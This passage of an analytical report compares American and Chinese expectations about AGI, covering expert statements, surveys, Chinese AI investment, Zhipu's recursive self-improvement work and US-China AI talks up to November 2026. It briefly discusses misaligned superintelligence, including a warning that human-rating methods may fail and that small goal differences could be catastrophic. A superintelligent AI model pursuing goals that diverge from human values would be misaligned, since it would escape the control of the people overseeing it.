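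Some Chinese scientists still warn publicly that superintelligence could be catastrophic. In February 2026, the brain researcher Zeng Yi and a *People's Daily* commentator discussed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing it. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng asks what will happen if superintelligence turns out to be "super-malevolent", and warns that even small differences between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe. He expects today's main method of teaching values to AI, in which people rate its answers, to fail on a superintelligence. He would rather go slowly than rush into something irreversible.

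Zeng's warning is about as strong as those of many worried Americans, and it appeared in *China Daily*, a state-owned English-language newspaper. The paper did add that the views weren't necessarily its own. Zeng ends by praising China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the official idea of a "community with a shared future for humanity", so he presents the warning as support for Chinese policy.

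His definitions also let him oppose superintelligence without opposing the AGI research that Beijing and Anhui are paying for. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool with "broad application prospects", and superintelligence as something like a living being that people might not understand. He gives no date for either in the excerpts. Like Gao's and Xi's remarks, the interview shows that people in China can talk publicly about AI's dangers, but it reveals little about timelines.

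### How short timelines reached Washington

American institutions also reward some claims about AGI more than others. Afra Wang argues in *Mandate of AI* that the AI industry defines the future in Silicon Valley and the state defines it in China. If so, the American equivalent of the Politburo lecture is a company's pitch to investors or the government.

Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

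Advisers and think tanks did more to establish ideas about AGI in government. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Several people who had worked at the commission or at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology moved into the Biden administration, which introduced the chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded work at the Georgetown centre and at RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

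After ChatGPT appeared, more of these officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Together, these beliefs make almost any policy towards China urgent. An official who expects AGI in 30 years can wait to see whether chip controls work, but waiting looks reckless to one who expects it in three years and thinks the first country to build it will stay ahead.

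Companies have also used the rivalry with China for other purposes, such as opposing regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies it says would help China win. Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI, wrote a widely read essay about a race to AGI, and soon afterwards started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) observes that laboratory leaders often say China leaves them no choice but to race, although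 they seem to feel more pressure from one another.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This makes its criticism of the foundation's network more credible, since it had a reason to soften it. But the article draws on a paper by its writer and colleagues that treats the race as largely a myth, so it naturally collects cases that support that view. It also shows who paid whom more clearly than it shows that the money changed anyone's mind. An official who read about GPT-3 in 2020 could have come to worry about AGI without a think tank's help.

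Talk of a race with China doesn't depend on expecting AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's lead on AI, wanted the world to run on American technology instead of Chinese, which makes the race a contest for customers. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, also prefers to see the race that way. Both views therefore have commercial backers in the United States, since chipmakers gain from a long contest for customers and some laboratories gain from the expectation that AGI is near.

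### Americans with nothing to sell

Many Americans with no AI company to promote also expect AGI soon, which is an objection to the claim that money explains American timelines. Ajeya Cotra, who has raised the possibility of superintelligence within a year, works at METR, which doesn't sell models. A significant minority of the mostly academic respondents to the 2023 conference survey also thought AGI might come soon. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he published *AI 2027*. According to Thorbecke, a researcher recently quit Anthropic and warned that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade.

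Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to classify. A company that predicted AGI only to raise money would seem to have little reason to ask for limits on its own work, but critics answer that limits protect whoever is ahead. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the whole American debate as a fight over who gets to define danger and write the rules. The warning brought Amodei little political benefit in the United States, though. Lin reports that President Trump dismissed such fears as a sick conspiracy.

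The reply shows that many people are sincere, but institutions can affect a debate even when everyone in it is sincere. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to join a laboratory trying to build it by 2029, or a charity preparing for it. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that people in the AI world spread the belief that anyone without shares in a leading laboratory will have no economic power in the future. People who believe this try to get jobs at the laboratories, where most of their colleagues will think the same.

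The choice of which experts get a platform could make the two countries seem to disagree sharply even if their experts held identical views and spoke honestly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in both countries 30 out of every 100 experts expect AGI within five years and 70 expect it later. American investors, donors and journalists are three times as likely to give a platform to an expert who expects it early as to one who expects it late, and Chinese officials and editors have the opposite preference. The ratio of early to late forecasts that the public hears would then be 90 to 70 in the United States, or 56% early, and 30 to 210 in China, or 12.5% early.

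Nobody has measured the real preferences, and a factor of three may be far too high or too low. But selection of this kind would help explain why surveys of researchers don't show the gap that public statements suggest.

### Optimism is not a forecast

Polls regularly show that Chinese people are more positive about AI than Americans. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited by the New York Times, 69% of people in China said the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% in the United States. These polls don't measure whether people expect AGI, though commentators sometimes take them as a sign that China doesn't believe in it. Someone could be optimistic because they expect AGI soon and think it will cure diseases.

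*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about young Chinese elites. In April 2024, Corvino and Li collected 1,028 valid responses, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University, through online forums open only to current students. They paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. The table compares the students' answers with American polls that asked similar questions in 2022 and 2023.

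| Statement | Chinese students who agreed | US adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| Large AI projects should pause for six months | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |

The students were clearly more hopeful and less keen on a pause, although the wording differed from poll to poll and students at two elite universities aren't comparable with a whole adult population. Only 17% of the students thought AI could threaten the human race, and the students, like American adults, ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of extinction. Yet 61% rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

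The question about intelligence comes closest to asking about AGI, but it uses the phrase "one day", so a student who expected superhuman AI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2130 would both agree. Corvino and Li also warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are safe. The responses were anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. Government policy favours regulation and cooperation, which may have raised the students' high support for both, though Americans favour regulation too.

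An earlier survey found more support in China for a pause in AI development than the lack of doomers there might suggest. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports answers that Zeng Yi and colleagues collected within a week from 566 people across China. About 27% supported the pause, and another 6% wanted to stop all research on large models. About 31% were against a pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. Nearly 91% wanted compulsory rules on ethics and safety for every large model used in public-facing services, though 86% still thought large models were good for society. The respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire about AI, so they may have cared more about the subject than most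 people.

Chinese optimism about AI may partly reflect a fear of being left behind. The magazine Asterisk connects it to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in Chinese state companies lost their jobs and people learned to treat each new trend as their last chance to escape. Someone who rushes to learn AI out of this fear will still tell a pollster that they accept it. Asterisk points to a survey in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% expected it to replace jobs. On this account, many Chinese people take AI at least as seriously as Americans do, and their enthusiasm doesn't imply that they expect it to remain a modest tool.

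### What they say in private

People's incentives explain why they might say something they don't believe, but don't prove that they did. Altman may have been promoting something in 2017 and still have been right about AGI. A Chinese adviser who talks only about factories may be following policy, or may have recommended that policy.

Leaked remarks are the closest thing we have to a test of whether experts say in public what they believe. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, treats the record of Liang Wenfeng's closed meeting with investors in May 2026 as a sign that at least one Chinese laboratory is more committed to AGI than Americans had assumed. But Liang had already said much the same in public, and his audience at the meeting was deciding whether to fund him. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in Washington told Thompson that other Chinese laboratories discuss recursive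 self-improvement on calls with shareholders. Chinese companies, too, seem to talk more about AGI when speaking to investors.

There is no comparable leak for Chinese officials. The Politburo published a summary of Xi's closing remarks in April 2025, but not Zheng's slides or the discussion that followed, so any discussion of when AGI would arrive isn't public.

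## Is China pursuing AGI despite its experts' caution?

Outsiders can't hear what China's leaders say about AGI in private, so American officials have to infer their intentions from what Chinese ministries and companies do. Whether China is pursuing AGI matters for American policy. According to Transformer, fear that China would reach AGI first was one reason for the Biden administration's chip controls.

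"China is racing to AGI" can mean that Chinese companies build advanced models, that some of them are trying to reach AGI, or that the state is directing an effort to get there before the United States. Commentators often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. But a company can build advanced models only to sell them, and it can aim at AGI without orders from Beijing.

### The case that China is not racing

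In September 2025, The Wire China published *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. By their account, China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and state support went into spreading AI through the economy, partly to reduce China's dependence on low-cost exports. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

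Nearly all of this evidence concerns the government. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Zhipu and DeepSeek had models that matched Western ones in 2024, but they say little about what those companies want. Their article in The Wire China therefore makes a good case that Beijing wasn't directing a race, but a weaker one that China as a whole wasn't racing.

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate, written in early 2025, compares Chinese and American spending. The Bank of China had just promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project for OpenAI, then intended to spend about $100 billion a year. The Chinese money was meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and data. An earlier national AI "megaproject" had spent only about $300 million, on dozens of small research projects.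 The sceptic adds that Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to approve a public release, a delay that a government in a hurry would probably not have allowed.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. But some of the sceptic's points about companies are now out of date. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up had a known valuation above $3.3 billion. By June 2026 Zhipu was worth $95 billion and its competitor Moonshot AI $30 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

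The sceptic also said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them, which the sceptic took as proof that no investor really believed in AGI. Since then, DeepSeek has planned a cluster of at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would be large by Chinese standards, but even if each chip matched an H100, it would have less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

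At a dialogue in Tokyo in December 2025, an AI specialist from a leading Chinese university said that hundreds of small and medium-sized companies were competing to make products with immediate benefits. The specialist granted that the big companies were also pursuing AGI, but said the idea was not driving Party policy or the investments of the many entrepreneurs and local governments that develop Chinese AI. Gregory Kulacki, who reported these remarks in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that co-hosted the dialogue.

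This account agrees with the published policy documents, but it comes from one unnamed person, who gave it to foreigners at a meeting meant to encourage cooperation. Kulacki also presents robotics as an alternative to AGI, whereas scientists such as Zhang Bo see robots as the last step towards it.

### The case that it is

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), three analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say in *Wuhan's AI Development* that DeepSeek's success confirmed a US-China race to AGI, and that other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share DeepSeek's goal.

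Hannas and colleagues' main example is the inland city of Wuhan. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, led by Peking University, opened in the same zone in 2022 with Zhu Song-Chun as chief scientist. It built a simulator of society that, according to a researcher at Zhu's Beijing institute, contains millions of virtual people. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor the movement of crowds. Hannas and colleagues think the developers also expect AI to become more general by learning from the life of a whole city, and they think Beijing will extend the system to other cities if it works.

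The Wuhan projects show that state institutions support research that its leaders call AGI. They are much weaker evidence of a race, because the resources are small. In September 2024, Wuhan's AI computing centre served about 300 companies with a capacity of 400 petaflops, roughly that of 400 H100s if the city's figure uses the usual precision for training. Hannas and colleagues say that China shares DeepSeek's aim, citing DeepSeek's description of itself and their own earlier work on Chinese research institutes. Neither source shows what the national leadership wants.

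The clearest statement of ambition from a large Chinese company came from Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, at the company's cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu called AGI inevitable but only a beginning, and described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the first, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, which Wu thought had already begun, it uses tools to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses people.

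Wu thinks AI needs two things to reach the third stage. The first is raw data from the physical world. A carmaker planning a new model now relies on customer surveys and internal meetings, but Wu says an AI with all the data from the company's vehicles could design a far better car. The second is the ability to learn continuously and to improve its own training systems and design. Wu also calls better coding a necessary step towards AGI, so this plan combines the American route with the embodied one.

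A guest columnist for ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first serious advocacy of ASI by a major Chinese technology company, though Wu gave no date for AGI or ASI. The speech was also a sales pitch, in which Wu predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive worldwide and presented Alibaba's as one of them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) to AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending in the previous decade. But that is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Alibaba would also need data centres to sell cloud services if AGI never arrived, so the investment doesn't prove that Wu believes his forecast.

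Helen Toner, then interim head of the Georgetown centre, drew a more limited conclusion from the speech. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, she said it was wrong to describe China as "focusing solely on applications". Some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI, she said, but the interest came mainly from smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek.

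DeepSeek and Zhipu say openly that they want to build AGI, and have spent accordingly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent, according to a source Jiang quotes.

In September 2026, Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan and set aside 60% of it, about $3 billion, for recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). Zhipu plans to train its next model on tasks and in software environments that the previous model helped create. Models will also generate and check much of the training data, with people inspecting samples, and help improve the software that trains and runs them.

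Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, announced an early result a week later. In two weeks, a Zhipu model had tripled the amount of work that the system running it could handle. In one case, the model traced a delay through code in two programming languages and found that the software was alternating between moving data and computing when it could have done both at once. Fixing this cut the time lost from more than 30% to less than 1%. Tang said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop already exists". People still set the goals and review every risky change. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI.

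### Work that nobody called AGI

Two other Chinese organisations did similar work without describing it as a step towards AGI. Qian describes a system that the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, presented in September 2025. It records how AI agents use tools on real tasks and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute calls this a "self-evolving closed loop" and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. It described the work in terms of agents' ability to act and the AI+ initiative's adoption targets, and did not mention recursive self-improvement.

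The other is MiniMax, which many in the Chinese industry consider purely commercial. It said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Anthropic reported a similar share three months later as part of an argument that AI was beginning to build itself. MiniMax said only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling".

Qian thinks both organisations are attempting recursive self-improvement by most technical definitions. That may be too strong, because a hundred new designs matter little if none of them works better at scale, and a company can automate most of its coding while people still make all the important research decisions. But the same doubts apply to American companies that report such figures. Qian doesn't think the Chinese organisations are hiding anything, because automated coding saves money whatever its users believe about AGI.

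These cases show why counting mentions of AGI in speeches and plans is a poor way to measure effort. Such a count would miss the Shanghai institute. It would include MiniMax, because its chief executive once compared the road to AGI to the Long March, but it would not show how much of MiniMax's code AI writes. It would also include Anhui's subsidy-seeking robotics companies. Because the Chinese term is ambiguous, two analysts could also count the same document differently.

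A change in vocabulary can also look like a change in effort. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). That September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage plan for AI that improves without human help (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Someone who tracked only the phrase "self-improvement" might conclude that China started on it in 2026, months after the Shanghai institute described its system.

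Frequent mentions may even reflect fear rather than ambition. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". A count of mentions would not distinguish this warning from Wu's speech.

### Does caution predict behaviour?

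Judging by Zhipu, cautious forecasts are a poor guide to what a company will do. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, declined to predict when superintelligence would arrive. A year later, the company committed most of a large funding round to recursive self-improvement, which its chief scientist still called far off.

A company can reasonably fund work toward AGI while doubting that it will succeed. As an invented example, suppose a company can spend 20 billion yuan on automating its own research. It sees only a 10% chance that this will lead to AGI, which would be worth 100 billion yuan to it. Otherwise it gets better coding tools worth 18 billion. The expected return is 10% of 100 billion plus 90% of 18 billion, or 26.2 billion yuan, so the project is worth funding even though it probably won't produce AGI. A company that put the chance at 50% would make the same decision, so an analyst could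 not tell the two apart by their budgets, even though they would sound very different in an interview.

Forecasts probably matter more when the work has no use other than developing AGI. Few companies would pay for a huge training run with no commercial purpose unless they thought AGI was fairly close.

### Companies and the state

Chinese companies build advanced models and are close behind the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months, though Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine.

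Some of these companies are also clearly trying to reach AGI. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek and Zhipu, which have raised large sums for the purpose. Alibaba has declared the same aim, but its spending would look much the same if it only wanted to sell cloud services. None of this shows how many other companies share the goal. Chinese companies give jacquesthibs the impression that they believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an obvious exception.

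The evidence is against a state-directed race to AGI. Beijing spends heavily on AI. In June 2026, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips. But officials describe the national computing grid as a public utility that should be as easy to use as a light switch (Zhang, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*). This plan would make chips available to everyone, whereas a government racing to AGI would want to concentrate them in a few laboratories.

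Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. This weakens the claim that the Chinese state has no interest in companies that pursue AGI. But the institutions may have invested for profit or influence, and Liang was already pursuing AGI before they did.

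China could still have a secret AGI project, though there is no positive evidence of one. The count of China's AI chips is about 800,000 H100-equivalents higher than the lowest estimate based on the work its AI systems do. That difference is large enough for a major secret project, but idle chips are a simpler explanation.

### Signs of a state-directed race

ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would reconsider its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their tone in public. The table lists more specific signs.

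| Indicator | Position in December 2026 | What would suggest a state-directed race |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | State money goes to chips, data centres, adoption and many kinds of research, with some investment in DeepSeek | The state pays for one or two laboratories to train models far larger than their customers need |
| Allocation of chips | Companies build their own clusters, and the planned national grid would serve all kinds of users | Officials take chips from cloud companies and factories and give them to a few AGI teams |
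| Central project | DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and others compete for money and staff | Beijing appoints a leader, merges rival teams and sets a deadline, or leading researchers suddenly stop publishing |

Spending is the easiest of these to misread, because even a very large budget for data centres may only reflect growing demand for AI services. How companies use their chips is more informative. Zhipu's cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, for example, runs finished models for customers, and JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan to offer capacity on another cluster of that size to companies across industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). If Beijing ordered companies like these to stop serving customers and train a single model instead, that would be much stronger evidence of a race to AGI than another speech about it.

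## How has the gap shown itself in official talks?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Since then, the two presidents have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, started a dialogue that has two names, and promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The two governments have published very little about how any of this will work.

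In 2024, roughly speaking, American officials pressed for safeguards against extremely powerful systems, while Chinese officials steered the talks towards more immediate concerns. This fits the idea that different expectations of AGI explain the slow progress. In 2026, though, President Trump has resisted guardrails, while Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control.

### Geneva, May 2024

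At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on the need for the talks. The two governments then announced different agendas. Washington's covered AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), also listed technological risks but added global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) quotes an American official who wanted an exchange of views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. The official said the two sides would also discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety".

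Scott Singer, who organises unofficial US-China talks on AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thinks the delegations were mismatched. He writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

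The contrast is less clear in the official list of participants. According to the White House, the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, as well as diplomats. The two officials who led the American delegation, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, worked on technology policy.

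The delegations differed more clearly in who ran them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with the technical agencies in support. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

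After their first meeting on AI, each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and wanted to keep lines of communication open. The Chinese called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Neither summary mentions AGI or loss of control, and the published complaints were about what each government was already doing to the other.

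The best evidence that expectations mattered comes from *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, which Karman Lucero, a China specialist at Yale, published in Project Syndicate that August. Lucero wrote that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the risks as rather abstract or distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Someone who thinks this way will want to talk about chips first. But Lucero also wrote that many of these experts considered the American approach disingenuous, or a ploy to keep China in second place. A Chinese official who believed that would have resisted safety-only talks even if they expected AGI in 2027.

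The meeting also produced little because nobody had planned for it to produce much. The Americans had ruled out a joint statement in advance. The obvious trade was for Washington to ease its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer, who calls this "chips for safety," notes that it was a non-starter in 2024 and thinks it should remain one. A week after Geneva, analysts at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks (RSIS, 2024).

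### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed, in effect, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

The Chinese position had moved further than the American one. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, pointed out in May that the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop and that China's military had not (quoted in Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). He called strict human control "a low bar to clear".

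The promise to keep launch decisions in human hands was easy to agree on, partly because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. A simple program that launched missiles whenever a radar detected an attack would break it, and engineers could have built one decades ago. An official who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who never expects it can both oppose letting a machine decide to launch. The promise also required no concession on chips.

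The sentence from Lima covers only the final decision, however. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and an officer has ten minutes to respond. The officer still decides, but relies on a false report. To prevent this, the two governments would need to agree on which systems may feed information to commanders and how to test them, neither of which the sentence mentions.

### Beijing, May 2026

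Little followed at first after Trump returned to office. Geopolitechs describes Washington as lukewarm about a safety dialogue then, with most AI negotiations concerning chips and computing power. Safety came up again in the spring of 2026, when American models became very good at finding flaws in software.

Singer, writing the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had also begun testing models for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Singer concluded that both sides were now concerned about such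 risks. Singer organises US-China dialogues and so had some reason to see an opening for talks, but the tests are concrete evidence of Chinese interest in these risks.

During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He said that Mythos had been a sudden jump in ability and that similar jumps were coming from OpenAI and Google within months. This is close to how the American laboratories describe progress, but Bessent drew a practical conclusion from it that doesn't require a belief in AGI. A criminal group that can use an existing model to break into a bank in Shanghai would do the same harm whether AI matches people in 2028 or 2048.

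The focus on non-state actors also avoided the harder problem that each government may want to use such models against the other, even though both want to keep them away from criminals. A protocol against theft by terrorists wouldn't stop either country's intelligence agencies from using them to look for flaws in the other's power grid.

The two governments gave the agreement on AI very different prominence. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. Trump had told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", and then that "we want to have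 some guardrails".

China announced the AI talks even though its advisers call AGI distant, while the United States, whose laboratories expect AGI soon, left AI out of its list of achievements. Beijing may have wanted the talks for the same reason as in 2024, to steady the relationship. Trump may not have wanted to look as if he had agreed to slow down.

### September 2026: one dialogue, two names

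The talks resumed in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, names Bessent and the vice premier He Lifeng as the two leads. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and said that the follow-up would also take place under that mechanism. The people negotiating tariffs were now in charge of the talks, which American security officials and Chinese diplomats had run in Geneva.

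Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the Americans arrived with a proposal for an alert system covering AI incidents that threaten national security. A version of it was among the results of the state visit. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on September 25, and Beijing published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from each account. The two passages match almost word for word, except that they use different names for the technology.

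| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the mismatch with Beijing's wording is largely branding. A reader who knew only the older meaning of "superintelligence" might think that Washington had founded a forum on superhuman machines and Beijing one on ordinary software.

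It is still unclear how far Beijing accepted the new name, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use it. But the Chinese text used "AI" throughout, and so did China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, a month later. Chinese officials may have accepted the term only for American documents, or the White House may have overstated the agreement.

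The older meaning is also still in use, which could cause confusion. The literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence" is 超级智能, which Chinese researchers use for AI far beyond human ability. If an American official proposes rules for "SI", a Chinese counterpart has to ask whether they would apply to every chatbot, only to the most advanced models, or only to systems that don't exist yet. Rules for every chatbot would affect thousands of Chinese companies, while rules for systems that don't exist yet would affect none.

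The two governments disagreed more substantially about what the dialogue could lead to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Chinese officials had taken much the same position in Geneva when they called for a central role for the UN. This disagreement has little to do with when AGI will arrive. China tends to have more support at the UN than in groups that Washington organises, so it would have reason to prefer UN rules for any important technology.

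The two presidents' remarks were also the reverse of what the forecasts of their countries' best-known experts would suggest. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump has more to lose from limits on an industry his country leads, and Xi heads a party that expects to control every important technology.

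### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York nine days before the next summit, Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These aims are closer to those of the American delegation in Geneva than to Trump's public remarks.

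Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that they had discussed SI, that both had a strong interest in it, and that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they hadn't defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of SI and wouldn't allow it. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

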